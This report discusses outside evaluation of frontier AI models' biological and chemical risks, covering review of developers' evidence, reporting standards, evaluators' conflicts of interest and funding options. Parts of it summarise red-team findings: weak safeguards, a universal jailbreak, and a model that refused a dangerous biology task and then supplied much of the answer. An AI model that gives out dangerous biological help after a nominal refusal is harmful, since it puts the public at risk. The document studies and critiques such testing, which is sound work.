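OpenAI could object that the prompts reflect SecureBio's opinion of what a model should refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol was also available only to a limited group of trusted organisations at the time, which is a reason to refuse less. But other models have met SecureBio's standard, so it is achievable.

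OpenAI's account of these models emphasizes its own tests and safeguards. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April, two weeks after SecureBio's access ended. In it, OpenAI described a full suite of safety tests before release, feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners and what it called its strongest set of safeguards. The card has about six pages on seven biological and chemical tests that OpenAI ran itself and less than a page on SecureBio's, which leaves little room for SecureBio's doubts about a motivated user. SecureBio publishes separate reports partly to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

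The two organisations agree that GPT-5.6 Sol is very capable. In August, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an updated version, which it treated as High in biology and chemistry and said had the safeguards described in the original GPT-5.6 system card. SecureBio's 66 percent figure came from the earlier release, so OpenAI may have improved the safeguards since. If it hasn't, the gaps matter more with many more users. The High classification shows that OpenAI thinks the model needs strong safeguards, but not how well those safeguards work.

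SecureBio did not say in either public summary whether the model had reached OpenAI's next threshold, Critical. OpenAI still made that judgement itself.

### Reviewing unpublished evidence

The clearest example of an outsider reviewing a developer's unpublished evidence comes from outside biology. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. Anthropic gave the nonprofit METR additional unpublished material. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

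That is a criticism of Anthropic's argument and does not mean that the risk was high. It is still more useful than another benchmark score, because METR examined the reasoning behind Anthropic's decision. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of its review, each with an appendix on how it had worked and what had changed. It promised a further update if changes in Anthropic's public report materially affected its opinion.

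The same Anthropic risk report had a separate chapter on known chemical and biological weapons, which METR did not review. SecureBio has also written about one of Anthropic's risk reports, and MCNAIR's reviewers cite SecureBio for a description of how this kind of check could work in biology. The assessor would get all the unpublished data behind a decision and answers to follow-up questions, then publish its own conclusions about the risk.

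Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can require an outside review of these reports but had not asked for one, according to The Next Web. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in the trust's position he would at least ask for a review next time.

The August report described a problem that no outside test of a model would have found. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and uses this feedback in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests did not run on these conversations. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The fault also stopped the system from recording flagged conversations for review.

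Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming, which left 62 others. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk, but said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

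In February, Anthropic called the risk from its models "very low" without considering these platforms. It now rates the risk at that time as "low". SecureBio could have tested the models for months without noticing the problem, because it was in a part of the company that an outside tester doesn't use. A reviewer with the internal files would have had to ask which traffic the filters covered, since Anthropic's staff had not listed the platforms as a risk. Unpublished evidence is more complete than a system card, but it still covers only what the company has thought to look for.

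Anthropic also had its own model Mythos 5 review part of the draft, with access to internal documents, chat channels and code. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published the model's criticisms. One was that a section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Another was that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment, when it could have published a more abstract version.

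A company's own product is not an independent reviewer, but both criticisms required information beyond the public report, and Anthropic accepted that they were fair. Mowshowitz took the report as a moderately good sign overall, provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, a condition that readers of the public report cannot check.

### An outside review of Mythos 5.1

MCNAIR's September 2026 review of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that a careful reader can assess a developer's conclusion and reasoning from published evidence alone. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model had probably not crossed CB-2, but were unhappy with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

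Their main objection was that the decision depended too much on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. The number was uncertain because Anthropic had not published the size of its panel. A small panel is a problem when the question is whether any expert found the model exceptionally useful. Suppose one in five suitable experts would have given the model the top rating. A panel of eight would include none of them about 17 percent of the time, while a panel of 30 would almost always include at least one.

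The reviewers also thought that Anthropic might have underestimated the model on the RNA test by giving it fewer resources than the human participants. The model could process a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), which the reviewers valued at about $50. They valued a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At those prices, two to three hours of a specialist's time would be worth 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, but this leaves out the cost of the model's processor.

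The complaint is reasonable, but a larger budget probably wouldn't have changed the decision, because Mythos 5.1 had already passed Anthropic's threshold on the test and Anthropic considered a pass insufficient evidence of CB-2. The reviewers' concern about future models is more serious. They said Anthropic had introduced no new automated CB-2 test since 28 May. If the automated tests stop being informative and expert exercises remain slow, Anthropic will have less evidence each time it releases a model.

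The most relevant objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. It had given outside organisations a near-final version to assess for other risks, such as models acting on their own. Several outside firms had contributed to the biological tests, but Anthropic did not report that any of them had checked its conclusion.

In their summary, the reviewers went further and said that Anthropic had not asked third parties for an assessment. They couldn't know that from the published evidence, because Anthropic might, for example, have asked a government institute for a confidential opinion. Someone who reads only a system card can't tell whether a check never happened or the company didn't mention it.

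Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the review. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) said governments should require developers to engage external evaluators and disclose results. The company also named UK AISI among the outside testers of Mythos 5.2 in November. Neither statement answers the reviewers' question of whether anyone outside the company had checked its decision on chemical and biological weapons for Mythos 5.1.

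### What STREAM asks developers to report

Better system cards would make this kind of review easier. In 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, McCaslin and colleagues proposed the STREAM standard to make developers' reports more consistent. It comes with a three-page template for developers and a checklist outsiders can use to grade a report.

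| Part of the report | Examples of what STREAM asks for |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which results would show that a model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability |
| Design and marking | The number of questions, how the test's makers set the marking criteria, and how well markers agreed |
| Getting the best from the model | The exact version and which safeguards were active |
| The model's results | Averages or best scores, uncertainty and the number of runs |
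| Comparison with people | Who the people were, how the testers found them and how their conditions differed from the model's |
| Interpretation | What would overturn the conclusion, how long staff had to consider it and whether anyone notable disagreed |

McCaslin and colleagues complained that developers frequently omitted basic details of their methods. They also cited OpenAI's testing of its o3 model, for which the company rewrote ProtocolQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods, as open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't repeat it or compare the new scores with earlier ones unless OpenAI explains exactly what it changed.

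STREAM came too late to influence earlier cards, but its questions are useful for assessing recent ones. Anthropic answered some of them fairly well for Mythos 5.1, for example by reporting that its chemists disagreed. But it did not say which result would have led it to the opposite conclusion on CB-2.

However, the standard mainly covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, while expert red teaming did more to settle the CB-2 question for Mythos 5.1. Epoch AI analyzed developers' biological tests and counted about 40 percent of Anthropic's, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's as benchmarks. Epoch argued that outsiders could clearly interpret only the benchmark results, because developers usually provided too little information about the other tests. The tests that readers have the best information about may therefore have the least influence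 on the decision.

A developer could also follow every STREAM recommendation and still run a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues make clear that STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test or the developer's judgement. Still, a complete report would give readers a better chance of noticing the problem.

### Who decides what becomes public

Some secrecy about biological tests is clearly justified. It is harder to settle who should decide what stays secret, because a developer can also use the same rules to hide an embarrassing result.

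SecureBio shows its reports to developers before publishing them. Developers can identify confidential business information, which SecureBio then redacts from the public version. Developers have no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable. When SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

These rules are clear enough for trade secrets such as a model's design, but less clear for results that are both commercially sensitive and unfavourable. A company might argue that the share of dangerous requests its safeguards miss is confidential. But SecureBio published the 66 percent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that OpenAI either didn't try to keep it private or didn't succeed.

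SecureBio decides which biological details are too dangerous to publish by using its own list of topics that models should refuse to discuss, consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. Developers do not have to consult anyone about their own reports. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic explained that the internal version contained proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses it was still refining.

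The last of these reasons is much broader than the others. A company may be right to hold back an unfinished analysis because it can mislead people, but such an analysis can also be the first sign that an official conclusion is wrong. Anthropic at least told readers that it had removed material and why.

Governments publish even less. UK AISI releases only a selection of its findings, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research. The only public account of CAISI's biological tests of GPT-5.5 is a section in OpenAI's own system card.

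Classified work is even harder to check, because the test's existence may be secret. A government may know from intelligence that a particular obstacle stops most attackers, and design a test around it. Publishing the test could reveal the obstacle. People with security clearances could review the work, but everyone else would have to trust their conclusions.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend a compromise in which an independent third party sees the sensitive details and provides a statement. This could work for confirming simple facts, such as that a test had 200 questions and that no one had leaked them. It would be less useful for a disputed judgement if the developer could choose the third party or leave out a critical statement.

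### When different results don't mean bias

Outsiders can also compare results from different institutions, but conflicting results don't necessarily mean that one institution is biased. UK AISI, a government institute, found that novices with AI had 4.7 times higher odds of writing feasible laboratory instructions. Active Site, whose trial was partly funded by an industry body, found no significant difference in how many novices completed its core laboratory tasks. Because the studies measured different outcomes, their results could differ even if UK AISI wasn't looking for danger and Active Site wasn't looking for reassurance.

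UK AISI scored written instructions, while Active Site checked what people had produced in a laboratory. Both results could be correct if AI helps a great deal with writing a plan but much less with carrying it out.

For example, suppose half of the people with only the internet can write feasible instructions. UK AISI's result would then mean that about 82 percent of people with AI can. In groups the size of Active Site's, that is 38 of 76 people without AI and about 63 of 77 with it. If only one in ten of those people can then do the laboratory work, about four would succeed without AI and six with it. Active Site found that five succeeded without AI and four with it, and chance could easily explain the difference from those expected numbers.

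The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the studies also differed in other ways, including the participants and the tasks. Either institution could still have been biased, but the calculation shows that bias isn't needed to explain the results. A better test would be to have the same people write instructions and then follow them in a laboratory, with half of them using AI throughout.

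## What conflicts of interest arise, and how are they handled?

An evaluator has a conflict of interest if it, or whoever funds its work, would gain more from one result than from another. An honest evaluator can have one. Some of the interests around biological and chemical tests favour reassuring results and others favour alarming ones, but none has been publicly shown to change a result. However, outsiders would struggle to see the most likely effects, which are on the tests an evaluator chooses to run, how it words a doubtful finding and whether it publishes anything.

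### The tested company pays the tester

OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for testing GPT-5.5, so SecureBio took money from a company whose launch its findings could have complicated. An evaluator in this position could please its client by softening its wording, without changing any scores. For example, its scientists might call a model's safeguards "unreliable" in a draft, while the final report says they "could be strengthened". Both phrases might fairly describe the same data, but only "unreliable" would worry a reader.

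People who test AI for a living are fairly open about these conflicts. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN said that people would always suspect a "pay-for-play business" of losing its impartiality. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said it is currently "nearly impossible" to be a purely independent evaluator. Both were talking about AI testing in general, but biology has fewer evaluators and clients, so each relationship between them probably matters more.

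Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and investors still find audits useful. But accountants have to follow detailed rules on independence. For example, they face professional penalties if they audit a company in which they have a financial stake. In the United States, a public board oversees them, and some of the rules date from the Enron and WorldCom scandals. AI evaluators have no equivalent rules, and no accreditor checks whether they are competent or impartial.

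OpenAI's treatment of SecureBio is the best evidence that a paying developer will tolerate criticism. After SecureBio's critical report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI invited it back to test GPT-5.6 Sol and gave it better access. SecureBio then published a low score for that model's safeguards and thanked OpenAI's Preparedness Team in the same post. This is encouraging, but it involves only one client. OpenAI would also have had trouble finding another evaluator with comparable biology tests, so a less specialised firm might not get the same treatment.

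### The tested company also controls access

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer for access to the model. Industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends outside assessments "where appropriate". In practice, the developer decides when an assessment is appropriate and whom to invite.

METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of their AI, doesn't accept money from AI companies, but it uses a lot of free access to their models. In February and March 2026, it assessed the models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller judgements.

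METR let any company withdraw without public mention until that company approved the use of its private information. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to the companies' redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Each of these choices is defensible on its own, and METR stands by its conclusions. An evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend, but readers don't know whether METR would have been as strict about a flattering claim. Letting companies withdraw silently is more troubling, because if a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR was finding and withdrawn, the public report could have looked the same.

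UK AISI, which taxpayers fund, also avoids comparing developers in its trends report, though it has security reasons. But METR and UK AISI both need developers to give them unreleased models, and both avoid the findings that would be most awkward commercially. This suggests that control over access can influence what evaluators publish even when developers pay no fee.

Access also comes with confidentiality, so the outsiders who know most about a company are the least free to talk about it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff to base any comments on AI companies only on public information. They can say that one company's model did better than another's on a particular kind of task, but should avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that a company has nothing close to a certain capability. A developer would be very unlikely to share its secrets without such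 limits.

The terms evaluators work under can improve. METR's earlier arrangements required it to get companies' approval for certain reports. In the 2026 exercise, the companies could redact their own information but had no right to approve the report.

### One evaluator serves developers and the authorities

SecureBio tests models for developers and also builds tests for CAISI and the European Commission. It could therefore help an authority assess a company that is also its customer. If the Commission fined OpenAI based partly on a SecureBio test, OpenAI might buy less from SecureBio. An evaluator could anticipate this and write slightly easier tests without anyone asking it to.

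SecureBio also risks marking its own work, because developers use its lists of dangerous topics to filter training data. SecureBio designed its 542-prompt safeguard test, BioTIER, to guide both what developers leave out of training and what their models refuse. A developer that follows SecureBio's advice will probably do well on the test, whether or not the advice was good. If SecureBio overlooked a topic when it wrote the lists, it may well have overlooked it in the test too, and an authority that used BioTIER would then miss it as well.

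If governments refused to hire anyone who worked for developers, they would have to design tests without the best specialists. Shared tests also make results easier to compare. The need for specialists is the usual argument for hiring them, but it is less convincing for the final judgement, which needs fewer people. The EU makes roughly this distinction. Its AI Act requires only the experts who evaluate models on the Commission's behalf to be independent of AI providers.

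### Donors have money in AI companies

Donations can also create conflicts of interest, because several of the largest donors made or invested money in AI. Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz have all held stakes in Anthropic and support AI safety work, directly or through their foundations. SecureBio tests Anthropic's models and gets some of its funding from Anthropic's employees.

A donor who owns shares in an AI company might prefer a quick launch with no awkward findings. But people who give to AI safety usually do so because they think the danger is real, and a biological attack involving the company's model would badly hurt its share price. This conflict of interest is harder to correct for than an ordinary fee because it could favour either result.

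METR's policy is stricter than most and bars donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR can still take money from people who invest in those companies, such as the funders of Schmidt Sciences, one of its supporters.

Developers also fund biosecurity organisations. OpenAI chose the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) as one of 14 grant recipients from more than 400 applicants, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used…*. The grant pays for an international system for sharing information about biosecurity threats from AI. NTI helps to convene the working group that includes Chinese evaluators, and it now receives money from a company with models to test.

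### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio

In August 2026, SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation for its Detection division, which looks for new outbreaks in wastewater and nasal swabs. Over the following year, the division is to cut the time between taking a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three, and extend its swab programme to three more cities. The grant is about four times what SecureBio spent in total in 2024, and more than fifty times its total income from customers that year.

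SecureBio's other division tests OpenAI's models. The OpenAI Foundation is separate from the company, but nearly the same directors oversee both, and the company has an interest in its models passing. The foundation's endowment is a stake of roughly one quarter in the company. For every $400 billion the company is worth, a 1 percent fall in its value would cost the foundation about $1 billion, which is the minimum the foundation has promised to give away in a year, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. A critical biology report probably wouldn't move the company's value that much by itself, but a long delay to a major model might.

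Some of the people involved have also worked at both the company and the foundation. SecureBio's talks began in May 2025 with a company employee who worked on national security policy. That employee later introduced SecureBio to Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder. Both then moved to the foundation, where the talks continued.

The foundation's money could have an effect without anyone there making a threat, because staff who test OpenAI's models know that their colleagues would like another grant. SecureBio says that a system large enough to protect a whole country would need significantly more money, so it will be looking for funders again soon.

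SecureBio and the foundation took several precautions. The grant can fund only Detection and places no limits on what any part of SecureBio may research or publish. The two divisions have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables. The foundation also wanted to review SecureBio's policies beforehand to make sure they would protect the AI group's independence.

These precautions deal well with the most direct problem, since the foundation can't order a change to a report and doesn't pay the people who write it. But they can't completely separate two divisions of one nonprofit that share a name and a reputation. Anyone responsible for the whole organisation has a reason to keep a $17.2 million donor happy.

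An early test of the arrangement came in April 2026, when SecureBio evaluated GPT-5.5. The foundation had been encouraging for months but had not decided on the grant, and the AI group's leaders knew about the application. They still published a critical report, in which they reported that the model sometimes refused a dangerous task and then supplied much of the answer. The SecureBio employee who negotiated the grant considers this the strongest evidence that the money did not influence the tests.

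A critical report is good evidence against the crudest kind of influence, in which an evaluator suppresses bad news to get a grant. It is much weaker evidence against mild influence, because an evaluator that softens its reports would still often publish some criticism to avoid suspicion. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that such an evaluator would criticise a flawed model 60 percent of the time and an unaffected evaluator would do so 90 percent of the time. One critical report should then raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the evaluator was unaffected from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

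The later report on GPT-5.6 Sol adds a little more evidence, because in it SecureBio compared OpenAI's safeguards unfavourably with those of other models, a kind of comparison METR tried not to invite. A more demanding check would compare, over several years, how SecureBio treats OpenAI and a developer with no financial link to SecureBio. It would need to cover drafts as well as finished reports, because softer wording would probably enter during drafting.

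The employee who negotiated the grant also pointed out that direct payment for assessments is a closer tie than the grant. When OpenAI covers the costs of a test, no separation between divisions keeps the evaluators apart from the money. This is a fair point about the structure, but the size of the payment also matters. If an assessment cost $100,000, the grant would be worth 172 of them. An organisation could turn down one assessment without much trouble, but losing the grant would end a large part of its plans.

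The grant can help OpenAI even if SecureBio and the foundation behave properly. OpenAI can point to the grant when critics accuse the company of neglecting biological risk, even though the foundation made it. This was the negotiator's largest concern, ahead of any effect on the tests. The worry is that money for detecting an outbreak could reduce the pressure on OpenAI to prevent its models from contributing to one.

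### Staff move between developers, institutes and funders

Many people in this field have worked for more than one of these institutions. UK AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI for two of its most senior posts. Former OpenAI staff founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of AI companies, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Donoughe went from SecureBio to RAND and still advises SecureBio.

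Funders hire from the same group of people. *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants for Health, AI Safety* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Jacob Trefethen moved to the OpenAI Foundation from Coefficient Giving. Both organisations fund SecureBio. There is no sign that his move affected a grant, but an evaluator looking for a second, unconnected funder may find someone it already knows there. Zaremba, the co-founder who met SecureBio during its talks, also set out the foundation's plans for making society more resilient to AI in *Resilience in the age of AI*.

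Former employees may go easy on friends or on a company whose approach they helped shape, and they may still own shares in it. Collin Burns gave up his Anthropic shares to run CAISI, but the White House still pushed him out over his ties to the company. Shares also create a conflict inside developers, where the employees who judge risk may own some. One Anthropic employee has argued publicly that holding shares barely affects their decisions, which may well be true but is hard for someone who owns shares to judge.

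People who used to work on a developer's safety tests can also be tougher critics, because they know which results it tends to leave out and what access it could easily provide. Banning them from evaluation would remove much of the field's expertise.

Conflicts of interest are harder to handle when they come from a job a tester might take later than from one they held in the past. A developer can usually pay more than a nonprofit or a government institute, and a tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to seem reasonable to it. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but its published norms don't mention a waiting period before a tester takes a job with a company they recently tested.

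### Governments want AI investment

The British government tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while asking both companies to support its new AI Biosecurity Lab. The companies are contributing credits and model access, not cash, as Stan (2026) emphasised in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The lab therefore depends on their continuing goodwill, because a company can more easily slow down a service than take back money it has already paid.

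Ministers could influence UK AISI without asking it to change a finding. They could announce a partnership with a company in the same week as an awkward report, or prefer that the institute criticise the company privately. UK AISI did publish its finding of a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, which does little to promote British investment in AI, but it did not name the developers.

In the United States, AI companies also supply the government that tests their models. OpenAI has a $200 million pilot project with the Defense Department and has deployed its models at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories, according to *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026). The pilot is worth about twenty times CAISI's annual budget. National laboratories also lend experts to the government's testing taskforce, so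 some of the people who judge a model's dangers may work for an institution that uses the developer's models every day.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a new programme that offers vetted developers and American government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's life sciences model. Agencies that rely on such a model for outbreak planning will want to know whether it is dangerous, but losing access to it would also be inconvenient for them.

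National rivalry creates another conflict of interest. NIST (2026) said that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network of testing institutes. An institute with that role might find it easier to publish bad results about a Chinese model than about an American one. CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI was a safeguard because the British institute had its own reputation to protect, but only a partial one because the two governments are close allies.

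Governments have a strong reason to want accurate results, because they would have to respond to an attack. However, the officials who would manage that response are rarely the ones who negotiate investment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes good measurement as a way to support "confident adoption" of AI. Accurate measurement and adoption are compatible as long as models do well. When a test suggests that a popular model should be harder to use, the two aims conflict, and the government has to decide which matters more.

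### Evaluators and biosecurity funders may gain from alarm

Evaluators have a reason to make each finding sound important because their funding is uncertain. Fewer people would pay for more tests if the results showed that AI offered attackers no help, and Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for outside assessments unpredictable and insufficient. SecureBio's AI group tripled in size in 2025, so it has more salaries to cover.

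Alarming results can also help to raise money for other work. When SecureBio announced the grant to its Detection group, it cited its AI group's finding that frontier models now outscore every human expert the group has tested in their own field. The grant creates conflicting incentives, because favorable results for GPT-5.5 would please the donor, while alarming results about AI in general would strengthen the application.

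Founders Pledge, which has funded SecureBio, tells its donors that forecasters expect AI models to become capable of helping with catastrophic bioweapons over the next few years. A charity like this relies on evidence from evaluators who depend on its grants. The charity and the evaluators may both sincerely believe the warnings, and may be right, but neither has much reason to look for evidence against them.

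Testers would most likely exaggerate through what they emphasise. Scale AI and SecureBio, for example, described an odds ratio from their novice trial as a gain in accuracy, which made the gain look larger than it was. This could easily have been a wording mistake, and the true gain would still have been striking.

There is also evidence against a general bias towards alarm. Kevin Esvelt, who co-founded SecureBio, ran a trial in which biologists did slightly worse with AI. Sentinel Bio, whose purpose is to prevent pandemics, helped pay for the Active Site trial, which reported no significant difference in its main result. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved a record score on one sensitive task, but said that the model's method would be inconvenient for an attacker to use in practice.

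Funders can also pay researchers to look for weaknesses in the tests. In October 2026, Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia received $3.4 million from the Hewlett Foundation to study how well benchmark scores reflect what people can do in a real laboratory, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). A weak connection would make several widely used tests look less valuable, including some that SecureBio licenses, so few evaluators have a commercial reason to pay for that study themselves.

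Developers could also benefit from moderately alarming test results, because a model that worries virologists might impress pharmaceutical companies. That advantage disappears once a finding is serious enough to require safeguards that block those customers.

### The rules evaluators have adopted

In late 2025, a group of outside evaluators launched the AI Evaluator Forum in San Diego and released AEF-1, a standard for their work. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers from organisations including METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI, as well as a former acting director of CAISI. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as a standard on independence, access and transparency. METR's staff and SecureBio helped develop it, so evaluators wrote the rules they now follow.

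SecureBio says it applies AEF-1 by asking for versions of a model without filters or safety training, disclosing which versions it received, and stating in its public report if the access was inadequate. It also chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing. The standard also covers its rules on disclosing payment, refusing fees that depend on results and keeping unfavourable findings. Separately, it publishes corrections when it finds a mistake or changes its mind.

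SecureBio has added its own rules to protect its questions. It withholds some tasks entirely. For the private tests it runs itself, it gives developers only overall results, so that they can't identify individual tasks and train a model to do better on them.

A developer can still see test questions that pass through its own systems. In August 2026, researchers reported a pilot that tried to prevent this. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, using special hardware and code restrictions to protect each side's secrets. Google still controlled part of the process, so AVERI had to trust it to some extent.

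The published rules differ most on money.

| | SecureBio | Apollo Research | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the company it tests | Covers its costs on some assessments and takes nothing for others | Generally charges a fair market price | Takes no money, but uses free model access |
| Fees that depend on the result | Refuses them | Refuses them | Takes no fees from AI companies |
| Other grants from the company or its foundation | Accepted one from the OpenAI Foundation, for Detection only | Refuses grants from organisations it tests | Takes no money from AI companies |
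| Donations from developers' employees | Accepts them | Not mentioned in its published norms | Refuses them from employees of frontier companies |

Under Apollo's rule, SecureBio would probably have had to choose between the OpenAI Foundation's grant and its work on OpenAI's models. The foundation and the company have almost identical boards, so treating them as separate organisations would be hard to defend. Apollo's rule is clearer, but it would have cost SecureBio's outbreak work $17.2 million in funding.

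Even Apollo's rule has a gap for grants from shared funds. The AI Safety Fund, which developers helped to finance, gave Apollo a grant in a round of 11 awards worth more than $5 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The grant may well fit the rule's wording because it didn't come from a single client, and it gives no single company much influence over Apollo. But some of the money still comes from companies whose models Apollo might test.

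Together, the rules deal well with payments tied to a result, and they prevent developers from removing findings from a report. They do less about assessments that go unreported. SecureBio plans to publish its own reports "when necessary and helpful for transparency and integrity", which leaves it to decide when that is, and readers have no list of the assessments that never led to a report.

### Repeat business

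No published rule removes the evaluator's need to be hired again. For example, an evaluator that did three assessments a year for each of six developers, at $100,000 per assessment, would earn $1.8 million a year, with no payment depending on any result. If one developer left after a harsh report, the evaluator would lose $300,000 a year, enough to employ perhaps two scientists. The developer would have broken no rule, because it paid for the test in full. It could say that its schedule had changed or that it had decided to do more testing in-house, and no outsider could show otherwise.

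Paying an evaluator only its costs reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it, because its staff still need work afterwards. Even an evaluator that takes no payment wants early access to the next model, because governments, donors and journalists take more notice of evaluators that have tested the latest one.

Reputation, by contrast, gives evaluators a reason to report problems. SecureBio's name is useful in a system card only if readers believe that SecureBio would have reported a problem. An evaluator known for leniency would lose value to all its clients, including governments. This protection is strongest when reports are public and other evaluators test the same model, because people can then compare the results and notice if one evaluator is suspiciously lenient. It is much weaker when the assessment is confidential and only one outside team has access.

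Evaluators could help readers judge this risk by publishing how much of their income comes from each developer. SecureBio discloses whether a company paid for an assessment, but not what share of its AI group's budget came from that company. If OpenAI provided 2 percent of the budget, SecureBio could afford to lose it as a client, but at 40 percent a reader would have good reason to look for a second opinion.

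## How else could these tests be paid for and required?

Evaluators would depend less on repeat business from developers if someone else chose and paid them. Governments, pooled funds or insurers could do this, but most current laws and pledges for developers seem to leave both the choice and the payment to the developer.

### Five alternatives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists several other possible sources of money, including regulators, industry levies and insurers. It does not recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best. The table shows how five arrangements could divide the four jobs.

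| Arrangement | Pays | Grants access | Runs the test | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Taxpayers | Developer, by agreement or legal duty | Government staff and suppliers | Government, though the developer may still decide on release |
| Levy | All large developers, by a fixed formula | Developer | A public or independent body, or evaluators it hires | The same body |
| Pooled fund | Developers, donors or governments together | Developer, to whichever evaluator the fund sends | The assigned evaluator | The assigned evaluator |
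| Audit required by law | The audited developer | Developer, under a legal duty | Mostly the developer, with an auditor checking | Developer, then the auditor on whether it followed the rules |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer, fund or government | Developer, continuously | Developer, with evaluators alongside | Developer, with evaluators free to disagree |

Under every arrangement in the table, the developer still has to hand over the model, so changing who pays doesn't by itself give an evaluator a helpful-only version.

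Britain already has the first arrangement. UK AISI reports annual funding of £66 million, according to Brundage and colleagues, and its staff's salaries don't depend on pleasing any developer. The main danger is political control, because a government that wants AI investment can cut the budget, replace the director or keep results private. The American government has already pushed out a director of CAISI. Governments can also be slow to buy outside expertise. NIST chose its five suppliers in August 2025, but SecureBio's first known order came two months later, and a developer can release another model in that time.

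A levy would make the companies pay without letting any of them choose the evaluator. At 0.1 percent of annual revenue, a developer with $500 million would pay $500,000, and one with $20 billion would pay $20 million, twice CAISI's annual budget. However, training more virologists who understand language models would take years, so at first a levy might mostly raise the fees of the existing specialists.

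A pooled fund could send an evaluator to each company. In its June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic suggested that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The AI Safety Fund already pools money from developers and philanthropists, but it makes research grants rather than assigning evaluators to particular models. Developers could reasonably object to random assignment on security grounds, because they might have to give a helpful-only model to a team they hadn't chosen and didn't trust.

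A law requiring companies to pay for audits is probably the quickest option to introduce, since it needs no new tax or testing institute. But a company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping".

Embedded evaluators would work inside an AI company for months instead of visiting before a launch. They might notice problems that tests of a finished model would miss, such as the biological filters that didn't run on Anthropic's contractor platforms. But evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may start to share the company's view of which risks are acceptable.

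Insurers could also pay for tests, and they have a strong reason to want accurate results because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. This works less well for biological weapons, since the damage from an attack could far exceed the limit of any policy. Some insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their cover.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Some of the best evidence on whether payment affects auditors' findings comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the state required highly polluting plants to submit an annual audit by an outside firm that they chose and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, carried out with the state's environmental regulator.

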